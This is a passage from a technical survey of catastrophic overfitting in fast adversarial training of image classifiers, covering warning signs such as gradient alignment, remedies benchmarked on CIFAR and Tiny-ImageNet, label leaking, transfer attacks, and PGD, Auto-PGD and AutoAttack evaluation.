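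The step size mattered a great deal. With α = 16/255, random-start training also collapsed to 0.00%. Wong and colleagues suggested that FGSM training fails because the network overfits to the restricted set of perturbations in the corners of the box, and that random starts help by adding variety.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by running PGD training with every perturbation pushed out to a corner. The network reached 50.64% accuracy under attack, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so training only on corners does no harm if the attack finds good ones. Their own explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation shorter. In Euclidean norm, its root-mean-square length is

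√d · √( ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε) ),

where d is the number of pixel values. At α = 1.25ε, this is 0.89 · ε√d, the length of a plain FGSM perturbation with a step of about 7/255 instead of 8/255. A shorter step stays closer to the region where the gradient predicts the loss well. At α = 2ε the formula gives ε√d, exactly the length of full FGSM, and this is the step size at which random-start training had collapsed.

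The explanation implies that plain FGSM with a smaller step should do as well as FGSM with a random start. With a step of 7/255 and early stopping, it did about as well, reaching 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for random starts and 36.35% for the full step.

Shortening the perturbations slightly can help only up to a point. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain FGSM training worked up to a perturbation budget of 6/255, and FGSM training with a random start worked up to 9/255. At 10/255, the random-start network had 0% accuracy under attack. Stopping training before the collapse preserved some robustness, but at 16/255 it gave 22.24% accuracy under attack, compared with 30.65% for training with ten PGD steps.

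*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) describes a later variant, N-FGSM, that uses stronger noise and leaves out the clipping. Its perturbations can therefore be longer than those of plain FGSM, yet it collapses less often than random-start training. This suggests that shorter perturbations are not the whole explanation.

### Three early warnings

The most direct check is to measure PGD accuracy on a small set of images kept for monitoring. Wong and colleagues measured it on a small batch of training data and stopped training when it fell. This left a plain FGSM network with 38.86% accuracy under attack, compared with 0.00% if training had continued. Pan used 1,000 held-out images once per epoch. Ten PGD steps on 1,000 images need 10,000 gradient computations, about a tenth of the number in an epoch of single-step training on 49,000 images.

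Batch size limits what the check can detect. At a true accuracy of 45%, the standard error is 4.4 percentage points with 128 images and 1.6 points with 1,000. A batch of 128 images is therefore enough to detect a fall from 40% to zero, but too noisy to detect a drop of a few points. PGD accuracy also gives little early warning, because it falls only when robustness is already falling.

Gradient alignment can fall earlier. Andriushchenko and Flammarion define it as the average of

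cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) )

over images and over random points x + η in the budget. It is 1 if the loss is linear there and near 0 if the gradients at the two points are unrelated. In their CIFAR-10 run, it dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse.

This measure needs an additional gradient computation. Teymourian and colleagues avoid most of that cost with a quantity they call PertAlign,

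cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η + δ, y) ),

which compares the gradient before the attack step with the gradient after it. Training computes the first gradient anyway to build the perturbation. It nearly computes the second as well, because the parameter update already sends gradients back through the network and needs only to carry them one layer further, to the image. For small steps, they show that 1 − PertAlign grows with the square of the step size and with how far the gradient turns along the step, so it measures curvature in the direction that the attack uses.

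In one FGSM run followed batch by batch, PertAlign and gradient alignment both began to drop at batch 3775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly diverged around batch 3825. PertAlign's advantage in this run was therefore that it needs less computation, not that it gave an earlier warning. Pan tracked a related measure, the cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack. It declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, and then PGD accuracy fell. He saw this decline with all three seeds. Since an epoch had about 380 batches, a check at the end of each epoch could easily miss it.

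The third warning is the share of abnormal adversarial examples, defined in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization* (2024) as training examples whose loss falls after the attack step:

a = (1/n) · (number of the n images with L(θ, x + δ, y) < L(θ, x, y)).

The one-dimensional example in the previous section is such a case. With plain FGSM, the count needs no extra computation because training already computes both losses. With a random start, it needs one more forward pass to get the loss on the clean image.

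Lin (2025), *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis that includes the same work, tracked the number of abnormal examples in random-start training at 16/255. A few appeared before the collapse at epoch 9, and their number then rose steeply. In the batch-level comparison by Teymourian and colleagues, however, the share of abnormal examples reacted later than either alignment measure. This share is easy to compute and can confirm that something has gone wrong, but it is a weaker predictor of collapse.

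The gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy is large after a collapse, but it is an unreliable signal because Pan also found gaps of 15 points in healthy runs.

### Explanations from 2025 and 2026

Researchers largely agree that the training attack no longer works by the end of a collapse, but they give different accounts of how the network reaches that state.

In Lin's account, a slight distortion of the decision boundary makes a few training perturbations harmless, and training on these abnormal examples worsens the distortion, which produces more of them. If this is right, suppressing abnormal examples should prevent the collapse. *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization* tested this by penalizing both the number of abnormal examples and how much the perturbation changes the network's outputs for them. With the penalty, random-start training at 16/255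 no longer collapsed. Pan lists a less successful later test on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, where a version of this method had a mean accuracy under attack of 8.74% and a standard deviation of 11.65 points across seeds. Such a wide spread around a low mean suggests that at least one run ended near zero. The penalty may have needed retuning for that dataset, so this result is stronger evidence against the remedy than against the explanation.

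In another chapter, Lin proposes that the network comes to depend on pseudo-robust shortcuts, which give correct answers on the training attack without real robustness. Perturbing the weights by different amounts in different layers during training prevented the collapse at 16/255.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor. In a backdoor attack, someone plants a small pattern in the training images, and the network learns to predict a chosen class whenever the pattern is present. The paper proposes that the perturbations of a collapsed network contain a faint pattern for each class, and that the network uses a separate pathway to predict the class from this pattern. That would explain why accuracy on FGSM examples can exceed accuracy on clean images. If this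 is right, discouraging class-wide patterns should prevent the collapse, and methods for removing backdoors should reverse it.

They tested both predictions at 16/255. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, random-start training ended with 0.00% accuracy under 50-step PGD. A penalty that pushes each perturbation away from the average for its class raised this to 21.00%. Fine-tuning all the weights on clean images for one epoch also restored a collapsed network, although they report that the collapse tends to recur. Fine-tuning only the first layers failed in all three runs. They found unusually large weights in collapsed networks, and penalizing large weights kept training stable in three runs out of three.

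These results show that the interventions work, but the evidence for class patterns is indirect. The penalty might help just by making the perturbations more varied. When Zhao and colleagues plotted the perturbations, the stable network's formed separate groups by class, while the collapsed network's overlapped completely. If the collapsed network's perturbations mainly carried class patterns, they should have been the ones that grouped by class, and the paper concludes that such patterns make up only a small part of them. Tramèr and colleagues found that the perturbations on ImageNet had become weaker against other networks too, which also suggests that the network was not recognizing a pattern.

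Pan explains the collapse by comparing the current weights w with their exponential moving average w̄, which gives recent weights more influence. He measures the network at points on the straight line between them. After a collapse, moving from w̄ to w removed 69% to 77% of the PGD accuracy, while the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%. Minimizing the training loss therefore does almost nothing to bring the weights back. These measurements parallel the one-dimensional example, in which a robust and a fragile classifier have identical single-step losses.

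His account predicts that the averaged weights will stay robust for longer than the current weights, and that resetting to them will rescue a collapsing run. In the plain FGSM run, the averaged weights kept 44% to 46% PGD accuracy while the current weights collapsed. He also tested resets on a different single-step method, which penalises differences between the network's clean and perturbed outputs. Two of four runs collapsed without resets, and none of four collapsed with them. As he notes, zero failures in four runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 53%. A reset at a fixed epoch rescued one collapsing run almost as well as a reset triggered by falling PGD accuracy, so the rescue comes from the averaged weights, not the detection rule.

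Resets did not prevent the collapse in plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too. Pan attributes this to a persistent bias in the drift. He does not say where the bias comes from, but Lin's feedback loop could cause it, so the two accounts may describe different parts of one process. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that after the collapse, the network has almost entirely stopped using features that several classes share, but this doesn't establish what starts the process.

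### How the remedies compare

Developers have proposed many fixes for single-step training, usually testing them with different networks and schedules. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) reimplemented over twenty methods and trained each with three seeds under the same conditions: 100 epochs, an 18-layer residual network, no outside data and a budget of 8/255. The table shows some of the results as mean accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent, with the standard deviation across seeds.

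| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Minutes on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.3 ± 0.3 | 16.6 ± 0.5 | 14.9 ± 3.8 | 33 |
| Random-start FGSM | 43.1 ± 5.3 | 21.4 ± 2.2 | 16.3 ± 0.7 | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8 ± 0.4 | 24.9 ± 0.5 | 18.8 ± 0.1 | 32 |
| N-AAER | 47.4 ± 0.2 | 22.7 ± 1.2 | – | 31 |
| GradAlign | 48.0 ± 0.6 | 25.4 ± 0.1 | 17.9 ± 0.2 | 94 |
| ELLE | 32.5 ± 25.3 | 21.2 ± 2.4 | 18.8 ± 0.2 | 49 |
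| NuAT | 50.1 ± 0.2 | 14.4 ± 3.3 | 10.2 ± 0.4 | 49 |
| LIET | 50.0 ± 0.2 | 26.6 ± 0.1 | 19.9 ± 0.1 | 43 |
| PGD | 44.3 ± 0.1 | 21.4 ± 0.2 | 17.0 ± 0.1 | 116 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5 ± 0.2 | 26.9 ± 0.2 | 19.8 ± 0.2 | 117 |

N-AAER penalises abnormal examples, GradAlign rewards gradient alignment, and ELLE penalises departures from local linearity. NuAT penalises differences between clean and perturbed outputs across a whole batch, and LIET removes information about the label from training. The fair comparison for all of them is PGD training with weight averaging, because the single-step methods also use averaging. LIET comes within half a point of PGD on each dataset in well under half the time. N-FGSM is two to three points behind on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and one point behind on Tiny-ImageNet, but takes no longer than plain FGSM.

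GradAlign works at this budget but is slow. On Tiny-ImageNet it took ten hours, longer than PGD training. It may also fail at larger budgets. Andriushchenko and Flammarion introduced it to make FGSM training work at those budgets, but in tests by Zhao and colleagues, training with it collapsed in all three runs at 16/255. The two studies used different networks and training settings, so GradAlign's success probably depends on tuning.

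Most collapses don't show in the benchmark scores. For each run, Pan and Yao evaluate the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy on held-out images, and the averaged weights can stay robust long after the current weights have failed. Plain FGSM therefore scores a steady 37.3% on CIFAR-10, although Pan saw it collapse with every seed he tried. A collapse shows up mostly as a large standard deviation or an unexpectedly low mean. By these measures, random-start FGSM and ELLE are still unstable on CIFAR-10, as are NuAT on CIFAR-100 and plain FGSM on Tiny-ImageNet. NuAT performs consistently badly on Tiny-ImageNet.

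ELLE's results on CIFAR-10 also show a weakness in choosing checkpoints by PGD accuracy. Its mean accuracy under 50-step PGD was 47.2% with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, much higher and less variable than its AutoAttack accuracy. These figures are consistent with two runs succeeding and a third having moderate accuracy under PGD but almost none under AutoAttack. Selecting by PGD accuracy would then have chosen a checkpoint with masked gradients.

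### A monitoring procedure

At every batch, the training code should log the loss before and after the attack step, the share of abnormal examples and PertAlign. These measurements need almost no extra computation. Every 50 batches, the code should run PGD with at least ten steps on one fixed held-out batch, which adds about a tenth to the training compute. At the end of each epoch, it should run the same attack on about 1,000 held-out images, for the current weights and for the averaged weights if the training keeps them. If the network uses batch normalisation, the code should first recompute the stored activation statistics for the averaged weights. Without this step, Pan's averaged networks scored no better than chance. The code should also save a checkpoint every 100 batches and keep those from the last two epochs.

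A falling cosine is a reason to look more closely. No published test sets a threshold, and the cosine tends to be lower at larger budgets even in healthy training, so the useful comparison is with its recent level. A sensible rule is to run the 1,000-image check at once if the smoothed value drops below half its average over the previous epoch. In Pan's runs, a decline of that size came before the loss of robustness.

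A developer can stop training when held-out PGD accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value so far. Pan chose this threshold because healthy runs never dipped by more than 6.5 points over 600 epochs, while the first bad epoch of every collapse showed a dip of at least 9.6. The margin is narrow and comes from a particular set of networks and datasets, so a developer with another setup should first measure how much a healthy run fluctuates. A higher threshold can react too late. On one seed, a threshold of 8 points led to a final AutoAttack accuracy of 50.61%, but with a threshold of 10, the reset came one epoch later, when the averaged weights had already deteriorated, and the run ended at 7.94%.

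A collapsed run is best rolled back to a checkpoint from before the cosine began to fall, since PGD accuracy may still look normal during the decline. The training also needs to change before it resumes, because plain FGSM will probably collapse again from the same point. In one of Pan's tests, such a run was reset 68 times in 100 epochs. Possible changes include a smaller attack step, N-FGSM, or multi-step training. Keeping the early checkpoint as the final model is another option, but it gives up some robustness. In experiments by Wong and colleagues, early stopping left plain FGSM seven points behind the best random-start network.

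Checking the selected checkpoint's cosine and testing it with a stronger attack than the one used for monitoring can reveal a collapse before the checkpoint is accepted. One collapsed checkpoint in Pan's experiments had 43.2% PGD accuracy on held-out images but only 7.5% under AutoAttack. Its cosine of 0.055 revealed the collapse. Another collapsed run looked robust on held-out images, with 59.2% accuracy under ten-step PGD and a cosine of 0.854, but had only 25.6% accuracy under 50-step PGD on test images. Pan concludes that the network had memorised the held-out data. However, the comparison changes both the images and the number of attack steps, so the gap could also arise because the ten-step attack was too weak. Running the 50-step attack on the held-out images would distinguish between the two explanations.

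## Testing with the single-step attack used in training

Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial training to cut a network's FGSM error on MNIST from 89.4% to 17.9%. They also tested the adversarially trained network with a transfer attack, which computes perturbations on one network and applies them to another. FGSM examples made for the original network caused 19.6% error on the adversarially trained one, slightly more than examples made for the adversarially trained network itself.

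The strongest possible direct attack would reduce accuracy at least as much as the transferred examples do, because an attacker who knows the network's parameters can use any perturbation within the budget, including those generated using another network. The direct attack must therefore have missed some adversarial examples. The 1.7-point gap is about three standard errors for 10,000 test images, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The transferred examples lower the upper bound on the network's robust accuracy from 82.1% to 80.4%.

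Before adversarial training, the FGSM test was informative because an error of 89.4% is enough to show that a network is not robust, even if a stronger attack would raise the error further. After training, the evaluator needs to know how much of the remaining accuracy reflects actual robustness, which FGSM can't measure.

### Opposite rankings on ImageNet

The gap on MNIST was small enough to overlook, but Kurakin and colleagues found a much larger one on ImageNet. They tested their Inception v3 model, trained with the single-step least-likely-class attack (Step-LL), against Step-LL and two iterative attacks. The basic iterative method repeats FGSM in steps of one unit on the 0–255 scale, and the iterative least-likely-class method repeats Step-LL. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the 50,000 validation images.

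| Attack | Training | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-LL | Standard | 30.8 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| Step-LL | Adversarial | 73.5 | 74.0 | 74.5 | 73.9 |
| Basic iterative | Standard | 31.4 | 28.1 | 26.4 | 25.9 |
| Basic iterative | Adversarial | 30.0 | 25.2 | 23.5 | 23.2 |
| Iterative least-likely | Standard | 23.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Iterative least-likely | Adversarial | 29.1 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

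At ε = 4, the adversarially trained network is 47 points ahead under the single-step attack but three points behind under the basic iterative attack. The second result doesn't prove that adversarial training made the network less robust, because the basic iterative attack is weak here. The iterative least-likely-class attack reduces both networks to below 8% accuracy. Accuracy under each attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, so each network should be judged by its lowest figure. By that standard, neither network is very robust at ε = 4, and the adversarially trained one leads by only two points.

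Even without a second attack for comparison, the single-step results show that Step-LL overestimates the adversarially trained network's robustness at ε = 8. The network's measured accuracy rises from 73.5% at ε = 2 to 74.5% at ε = 8. True robust accuracy can't rise with ε, because the larger budget includes every perturbation in the smaller one. Step-LL must therefore be missing adversarial examples at ε = 8 that it found at ε = 2.

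Kurakin and colleagues also varied the network's width and measured the ratio of accuracy under attack to clean accuracy. This ratio approached 1 under single-step attacks for adversarially trained networks twice the normal width. They concluded that larger networks gain more robustness from adversarial training. But a larger network may also reach the degenerate solution, in which training weakens the attack, more easily, which would also raise the ratio. The ratio also tended to grow with size under iterative attacks, with some exceptions, but it never came close to 1.

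### Label leaking

In the same experiments, the network trained with FGSM was more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones. It classified 76.6% of clean images correctly, and between 86.2% and 88.7% of FGSM images, depending on ε. At ε = 8, the attack corrected at least half of the network's mistakes on clean images.

Kurakin and colleagues named this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation, and a single gradient step changes the image in a simple, predictable way. They proposed that the network learns to recognise this change and infer the label from it. They count a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial example made using the true label but misclassifies the corresponding example made without it.

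They recommend that evaluators avoid FGSM with the true label and instead use the class the network predicts or target the least likely class, as Step-LL does. A network they trained and tested with Step-LL had 77.3% accuracy on clean images and 72.0% to 73.4% under attack, so accuracy no longer rose under attack. But a network with the same kind of training fell to 7.5% accuracy in the iterative results above, so removing the true label makes the score look plausible without making the attack strong.

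Label leaking was much weaker on MNIST. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the classifier from 2014 and found at most 79 leaked labels among the 10,000 test images. That is 0.8 percentage points of accuracy, too little to explain the whole gap between the direct and the transferred attack.

Later work cast doubt on the idea that the network infers the label from the perturbation. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, trained a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with Step-LL, so the training perturbations never used the true label. The network had 95.2% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 16, compared with 92.3% on clean images. An iterative attack at ε = 4 reduced its accuracy to 9.2%. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) also reports higher accuracy under FGSM than on clean images, for networks trained with either FGSM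 or least-likely-class targets. Kurakin and colleagues' own results show a milder effect in a network trained with randomly chosen target classes, which had 73.0% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 2 but 76.5% at ε = 8.

Na and colleagues attribute the effect to the shape of the loss. They measured the average correlation, over 128 images, between the gradients at a clean image and at its FGSM example. After single-step training, the correlation was slightly negative for perturbations of about 1 to 3 on the 0–255 scale. Where it is negative, moving further in the original direction lowers the loss, so a longer FGSM step can be less effective than a shorter one.

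The earlier one-dimensional example shows how this could raise accuracy above its clean level. Suppose the whole margin curve is lower by 1.10, so the network misclassifies the clean input with a margin of −0.10. FGSM with the true label still steps to δ = −0.03, where the margin is now 0.02 and the prediction becomes correct. FGSM with the incorrect predicted label steps the other way to δ = +0.03, where the margin is −1.76 and the prediction stays wrong. The label has leaked by Kurakin and colleagues' definition, even though this network recognises no pattern, so their definition can't distinguish between the two explanations.

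One of their comparisons gives some support to the idea of label reading. When they trained with FGSM on the predicted label and tested with ordinary FGSM at ε = 4, accuracy was only 42.0%, compared with 82.8% after training with the true label and 39.0% without adversarial training. The two training attacks differ only on images that the network misclassifies. On those images, a perturbation based on the predicted label does not reveal the true one, so the network would gain nothing by learning to read it. However, the low accuracy could also arise because most predictions are wrong early in training, and an attack that pushes an image away from a wrong class may be too weak for the network to learn anything from it.

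Both mechanisms may operate, perhaps in different proportions on different datasets. An evaluator doesn't need to know how much each contributes, because in either case, higher accuracy on adversarial examples than on clean ones shows that the attack has failed as a test.

### Perturbations from other networks

A transfer attack does not use the tested network's gradients. Tramèr and colleagues computed Step-LL perturbations at ε = 16/256 on several ImageNet networks and applied them to the others, using 10,000 test images. The table shows the error rates in per cent for three of the source networks.

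| Network under test | Its own perturbations | From standard Inception v4 | From standard Inception v3 | From standard Inception ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Inception v3 | 69.6 | 43.8 | – | 42.1 |
| Adversarially trained Inception v3 | 26.6 | 36.3 | 35.6 | 35.2 |
| Adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2 | 21.4 | 31.0 | 30.3 | 30.6 |

The standard network's own perturbations are by far the most damaging to it, but after single-step training, every transferred attack in the table does more damage than the direct one. The adversarially trained Inception v3 had 22.0% error on clean images. The direct attack added less than five percentage points to this, while perturbations from Inception v4 added 14. The same Inception v4 perturbations caused 43.8% error on the standard network, so adversarial training still helped against transferred attacks, but the direct test greatly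 exaggerated the improvement.

A single-step test can also rank defences in the wrong order. Tramèr and colleagues compared this network with one of their ensemble-trained networks, which had learned partly from perturbations computed on other, fixed networks. Under direct Step-LL, the ensemble-trained network had 43.3% error, compared with 26.6% for this network. Under the strongest of a set of transferred attacks, it had 33.4% error, compared with 40.8%, though direct iterative attacks did similar damage to both. The ensemble-trained network did worse under direct Step-LL partly because it had trained on fewer of its own Step-LL examples, and partly because its gradients were more accurate, which made the attack more effective.

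Measured accuracy depends on which network generates the adversarial examples. Na and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16. FGSM examples from a standard network reduced its accuracy to 66.7%, but those from a second network with the same adversarial training left it at 82.7%, presumably because the second network's gradients had become misleading in the same way. With an iterative attack, the second network was the better source and reduced accuracy to 28.5%. It is therefore safer to test with examples from both a standard network and a separately trained copy of the defended one, using an iterative attack for the copy.

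Single-step attacks are still useful for computing perturbations on a standard network to use against another network. Kurakin and colleagues measured how often examples that fooled one standard Inception network also fooled another. At ε = 16, the rate was 47% to 59% for FGSM and 9% to 15% for the iterative least-likely-class attack. They suggest that iterative attacks fit the source network's parameters too closely.

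An evaluator without a second network can compute adversarial examples on earlier versions of the network being tested. Vivek, Mopuri and Babu (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Training*, saved a network after every epoch of FGSM training, computed FGSM examples on each saved version and tested them all on the final network. Examples from early versions lowered its accuracy much more than examples from late ones. This fits the account that single-step training starts with useful gradients and later loses them. Vivek et al. propose reporting the lowest accuracy over all the saved versions. For an FGSM-trained network on CIFAR-10, this was 56.1% at ε = 8/255 and 22.9% at 16/255.

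Vivek and colleagues' worst-case score is still an upper bound, and it can fail in the same way as FGSM. When they trained networks on examples from the saved versions, worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 rose to 79.3%, far above the roughly 50% that the best methods reached under AutoAttack in Pan and Yao's benchmark. On CIFAR-100, it was 65.4% at 8/255 and 67.4% at 16/255, the same impossible rise as before. The networks had probably learned during training to defeat this particular test.

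### A random step before the gradient

Tramèr and colleagues also repaired the direct attack without adding a second gradient computation. If the loss is misleading only very close to the image, the attack can move away from the image before it computes the gradient. Their attack, R+FGSM, first takes a step of size α in a random direction and then spends the rest of the budget on a gradient-sign step:

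x′ = x + α · sign(z), with z drawn from a normal distribution,

x″ = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x′, y)).

R+Step-LL is the same attack with the least likely class as its target. The ImageNet experiments used ε = 16/256 and α = ε/2. The table gives error rates in per cent and includes a two-step iterative version of Step-LL for comparison.

| Inception v3 | Step-LL | R+Step-LL | Two-step iterative |
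|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.6 | 80.0 | 86.3 |
| Adversarial training | 26.6 | 64.8 | 58.3 |

On the adversarially trained network, the random step more than doubled the error. The two-step attack computes two gradients but caused fewer errors than R+Step-LL, which computes one. So a random direction was more effective than the direction of the network's gradient for the first half of the perturbation. On the standard network, the second gradient helped the attack more than the random step did, as usual.

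In the one-dimensional example, the budget is 0.03 and the random half-step goes to δ = +0.015 or δ = −0.015 with equal probability. The margin decreases to the right at both points, so the gradient step adds the remaining 0.015 in either case. Starting from +0.015, the attack reaches +0.03, where the margin is −0.66, and succeeds. Starting from −0.015, it returns to the clean input, where the margin is 1.00, and fails. The attack therefore succeeds in half of its draws, whereas plain FGSM always fails. With five independent draws, the probability of at least one success is 97%. An image has many pixels, each with its own random sign, so the chance of success there has no such simple value.

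A random step uses part of the allowed perturbation in a random direction, so it can weaken the attack when the gradient at the image is already good. Tramèr and colleagues saw a slight case of this on MNIST, among several networks they had trained with FGSM using the predicted label to prevent label leaking. One convolutional network, which randomly blanked input pixels and had kept more useful gradients, had 11.6% error under FGSM and 11.1% with the random step. For the same architecture without the blanking, the random step raised the error from 4.3% to 40.6%.

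R+FGSM is a better test than FGSM only if the network did not train on it. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on R+FGSM examples. Its accuracy exceeded 90% under R+FGSM but was 18.0% under 20-step PGD.

### What a single-step test can still show

Low accuracy under FGSM still shows that a classifier is not robust, however it was trained, so FGSM is a useful quick check. If accuracy collapses, the evaluator does not need to run a slower attack.

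After single-step training, a good score against the same attack does not show that a classifier is robust. The score is clearly unreliable if accuracy under attack exceeds clean accuracy or rises with ε, or if a transferred attack is stronger than the direct one. A score without these signs can still be misleading. At ε = 4, Kurakin and colleagues' network had a plausible 74.0% accuracy under Step-LL, below its clean accuracy, but almost no robustness. Scores usually overstate robustness less after multi-step training, but only a stronger attack can confirm that.

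Single-step scores are still used. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) compares defences for Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn the functions on their connections instead of fixed weights. It ranks the defences by accuracy under FGSM on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and adversarial training comes first. Two defences designed to give provable guarantees gain much less. Such a ranking favours any network that has learned to weaken FGSM, and it does not account for guarantees that hold against every attack within the budget.

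*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) gives medical prediction models a security score in which FGSM robustness counts for 35%. Two of the models are ensembles of decision trees trained with FGSM perturbations, and both receive the maximum FGSM score of 1.000. Decision trees have no useful gradients, so the test computes its perturbations on a logistic regression fitted to part of the training data. Eniolade acknowledges that the test can't distinguish real resistance from a failed attack.

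Label leaking is a third possibility. The gradient of a logistic regression has the same signs for every patient with the same label, so an attack that uses the true label shifts all those patients in the same direction. A model trained on these examples could learn to recognise the label from the shift. Which possibility is correct matters for the breast cancer model's overall verdict. The model scores 90.4 out of 100 and needs 80 to be approved for production, but it would fall short if its FGSM score were below about 0.70.

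*Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (2026) trains classifiers for phishing and network intrusion with FGSM examples making up 20% of each batch, then measures their robustness to both FGSM and a second attack, PGD. Robustness improves under both, so the gain is not limited to the attack used in training.

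## Testing with stronger attacks and measuring the smallest perturbation

PGD is the usual next test after FGSM, but it is stronger only if its settings let it search the perturbation budget properly. The evaluator chooses the number and size of the steps, the number of random restarts and the loss function the attack tries to increase. With poor choices, PGD can miss adversarial examples that FGSM finds.

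### What a PGD result depends on

PGD with n steps of size α can change each pixel by at most nα. If the attack starts from the clean input and nα is smaller than ε, it cannot reach the edge of the perturbation budget. Moving from one edge to the opposite edge requires nα to be at least 2ε. In Pan's three-step attack, which missed a collapse during training, nα was smaller than ε.

An attack may get stuck near its starting point even when it has enough steps to travel far enough. In the one-dimensional example, a small bump at the clean input hides a steep fall in the margin to its right. Suppose PGD starts at the clean input and takes steps of 0.0075, a quarter of the budget. The first step goes left to −0.0075. The gradient there points right, so the second step returns to 0, and PGD keeps alternating between these two points, getting no further in a thousand steps than in one.

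Random starts solve this. Every start to the right of the bump, above 0.002, leads to a misclassified point, and these starts make up 0.028/0.06 = 47% of the budget. Five independent restarts therefore all fail at most 0.53⁵ = 4% of the time. Some starts on the left also succeed because their steps carry them over the bump, which raises the success rate to 70% and lowers the chance that all five fail to 0.2%. On real images, restarts can all fail if the gradients are misleading across most of the budget, so an evaluator can't calculate in advance how many are enough but can add restarts until the accuracy stops falling.

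A large number of steps is weak evidence that an attack was strong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran 1,000 steps of PGD with momentum on adversarially trained networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, using seven step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. The loss levelled off after a few steps unless the step size was extremely small, and very small steps did not produce a better final result.

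The loss function can matter more than any of these settings. Most evaluators use cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Let zᵢ be the score for class i and pᵢ the probability that the classifier derives from the scores. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the input is

∇ₓL = (p_y − 1) ∇ₓz_y + Σ pᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ, summed over the classes i other than y.

If the classifier is almost certain of the true class, p_y is close to 1 and every other pᵢ is close to 0, so the gradient is close to zero. A computer may round it to exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction in which to step. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant is enough to cause this without changing any prediction.

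Croce and Hein found such a case in a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019. The gradient was zero in almost every coordinate, and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the scores by a constant before running the same attack gave a much lower accuracy.

This failure should be less common after adversarial training, which tends to make predictions less confident. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) checked a large set of CIFAR-10 networks built to resist l-infinity perturbations and found most significantly underconfident. The only overconfident networks were a standard one and one by Ding and colleagues, whose training method aims to maximise the margin.

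### Auto-PGD and a loss that ignores scale

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD so that the evaluator doesn't have to choose a step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole range of allowed perturbations, and checks its progress at fixed points. With 100 steps, the first checks come after steps 22, 41 and 57. At each check, Auto-PGD halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check increased the loss. It also halves the step size if the last check left it unchanged and the best loss has not improved since then. After each halving, it resumes from the best point so far. Each step also keeps part of the previous step's movement.

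In the one-dimensional example, Auto-PGD succeeds when started from the clean input. Its first step reaches the left edge at −0.03. From there the gradient points right, and the second step, shortened by the momentum rule, lands at 0.0075, beyond the bump. The third step reaches 0.03, where the label is wrong. Ordinary PGD with steps of 2ε also succeeds, in two steps.

The same thing happens with real networks. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy beat the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of 43 networks. Most of the exceptions had masked gradients, and fixed steps of 2ε worked best on them. An evaluator should suspect masking when steps this large work better than moderate ones.

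To fix the problem with cross-entropy, Croce and Hein use the difference of logits ratio, or DLR, loss:

DLR = −(z_y − the highest other score) / (the highest score − the third-highest score).

For scores of 5, 3 and 1, with the first class correct, the DLR loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves it at −0.5, while the cross-entropy drops from 0.14 to almost zero. The DLR loss is positive only if the prediction is wrong.

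Average accuracy across the 43 networks was 54.84% under the most reliable fixed-step version of PGD with cross-entropy and 50.47% with DLR. Under Auto-PGD, it was 54.00% and 48.53%. Switching from cross-entropy to DLR therefore lowered the accuracy estimate by four to five points, while switching to Auto-PGD's step rule lowered it by one or two. Using a simple output margin as the loss also worked well on average, but on individual networks it was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than five points better.

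### AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings. The first is Auto-PGD with 100 steps on the cross-entropy loss. The second is Auto-PGD with 100 steps on a targeted DLR loss for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, also with nine targets. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search with 5,000 queries that uses the classifier's scores but not its gradients. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four, so each attack needs to run only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

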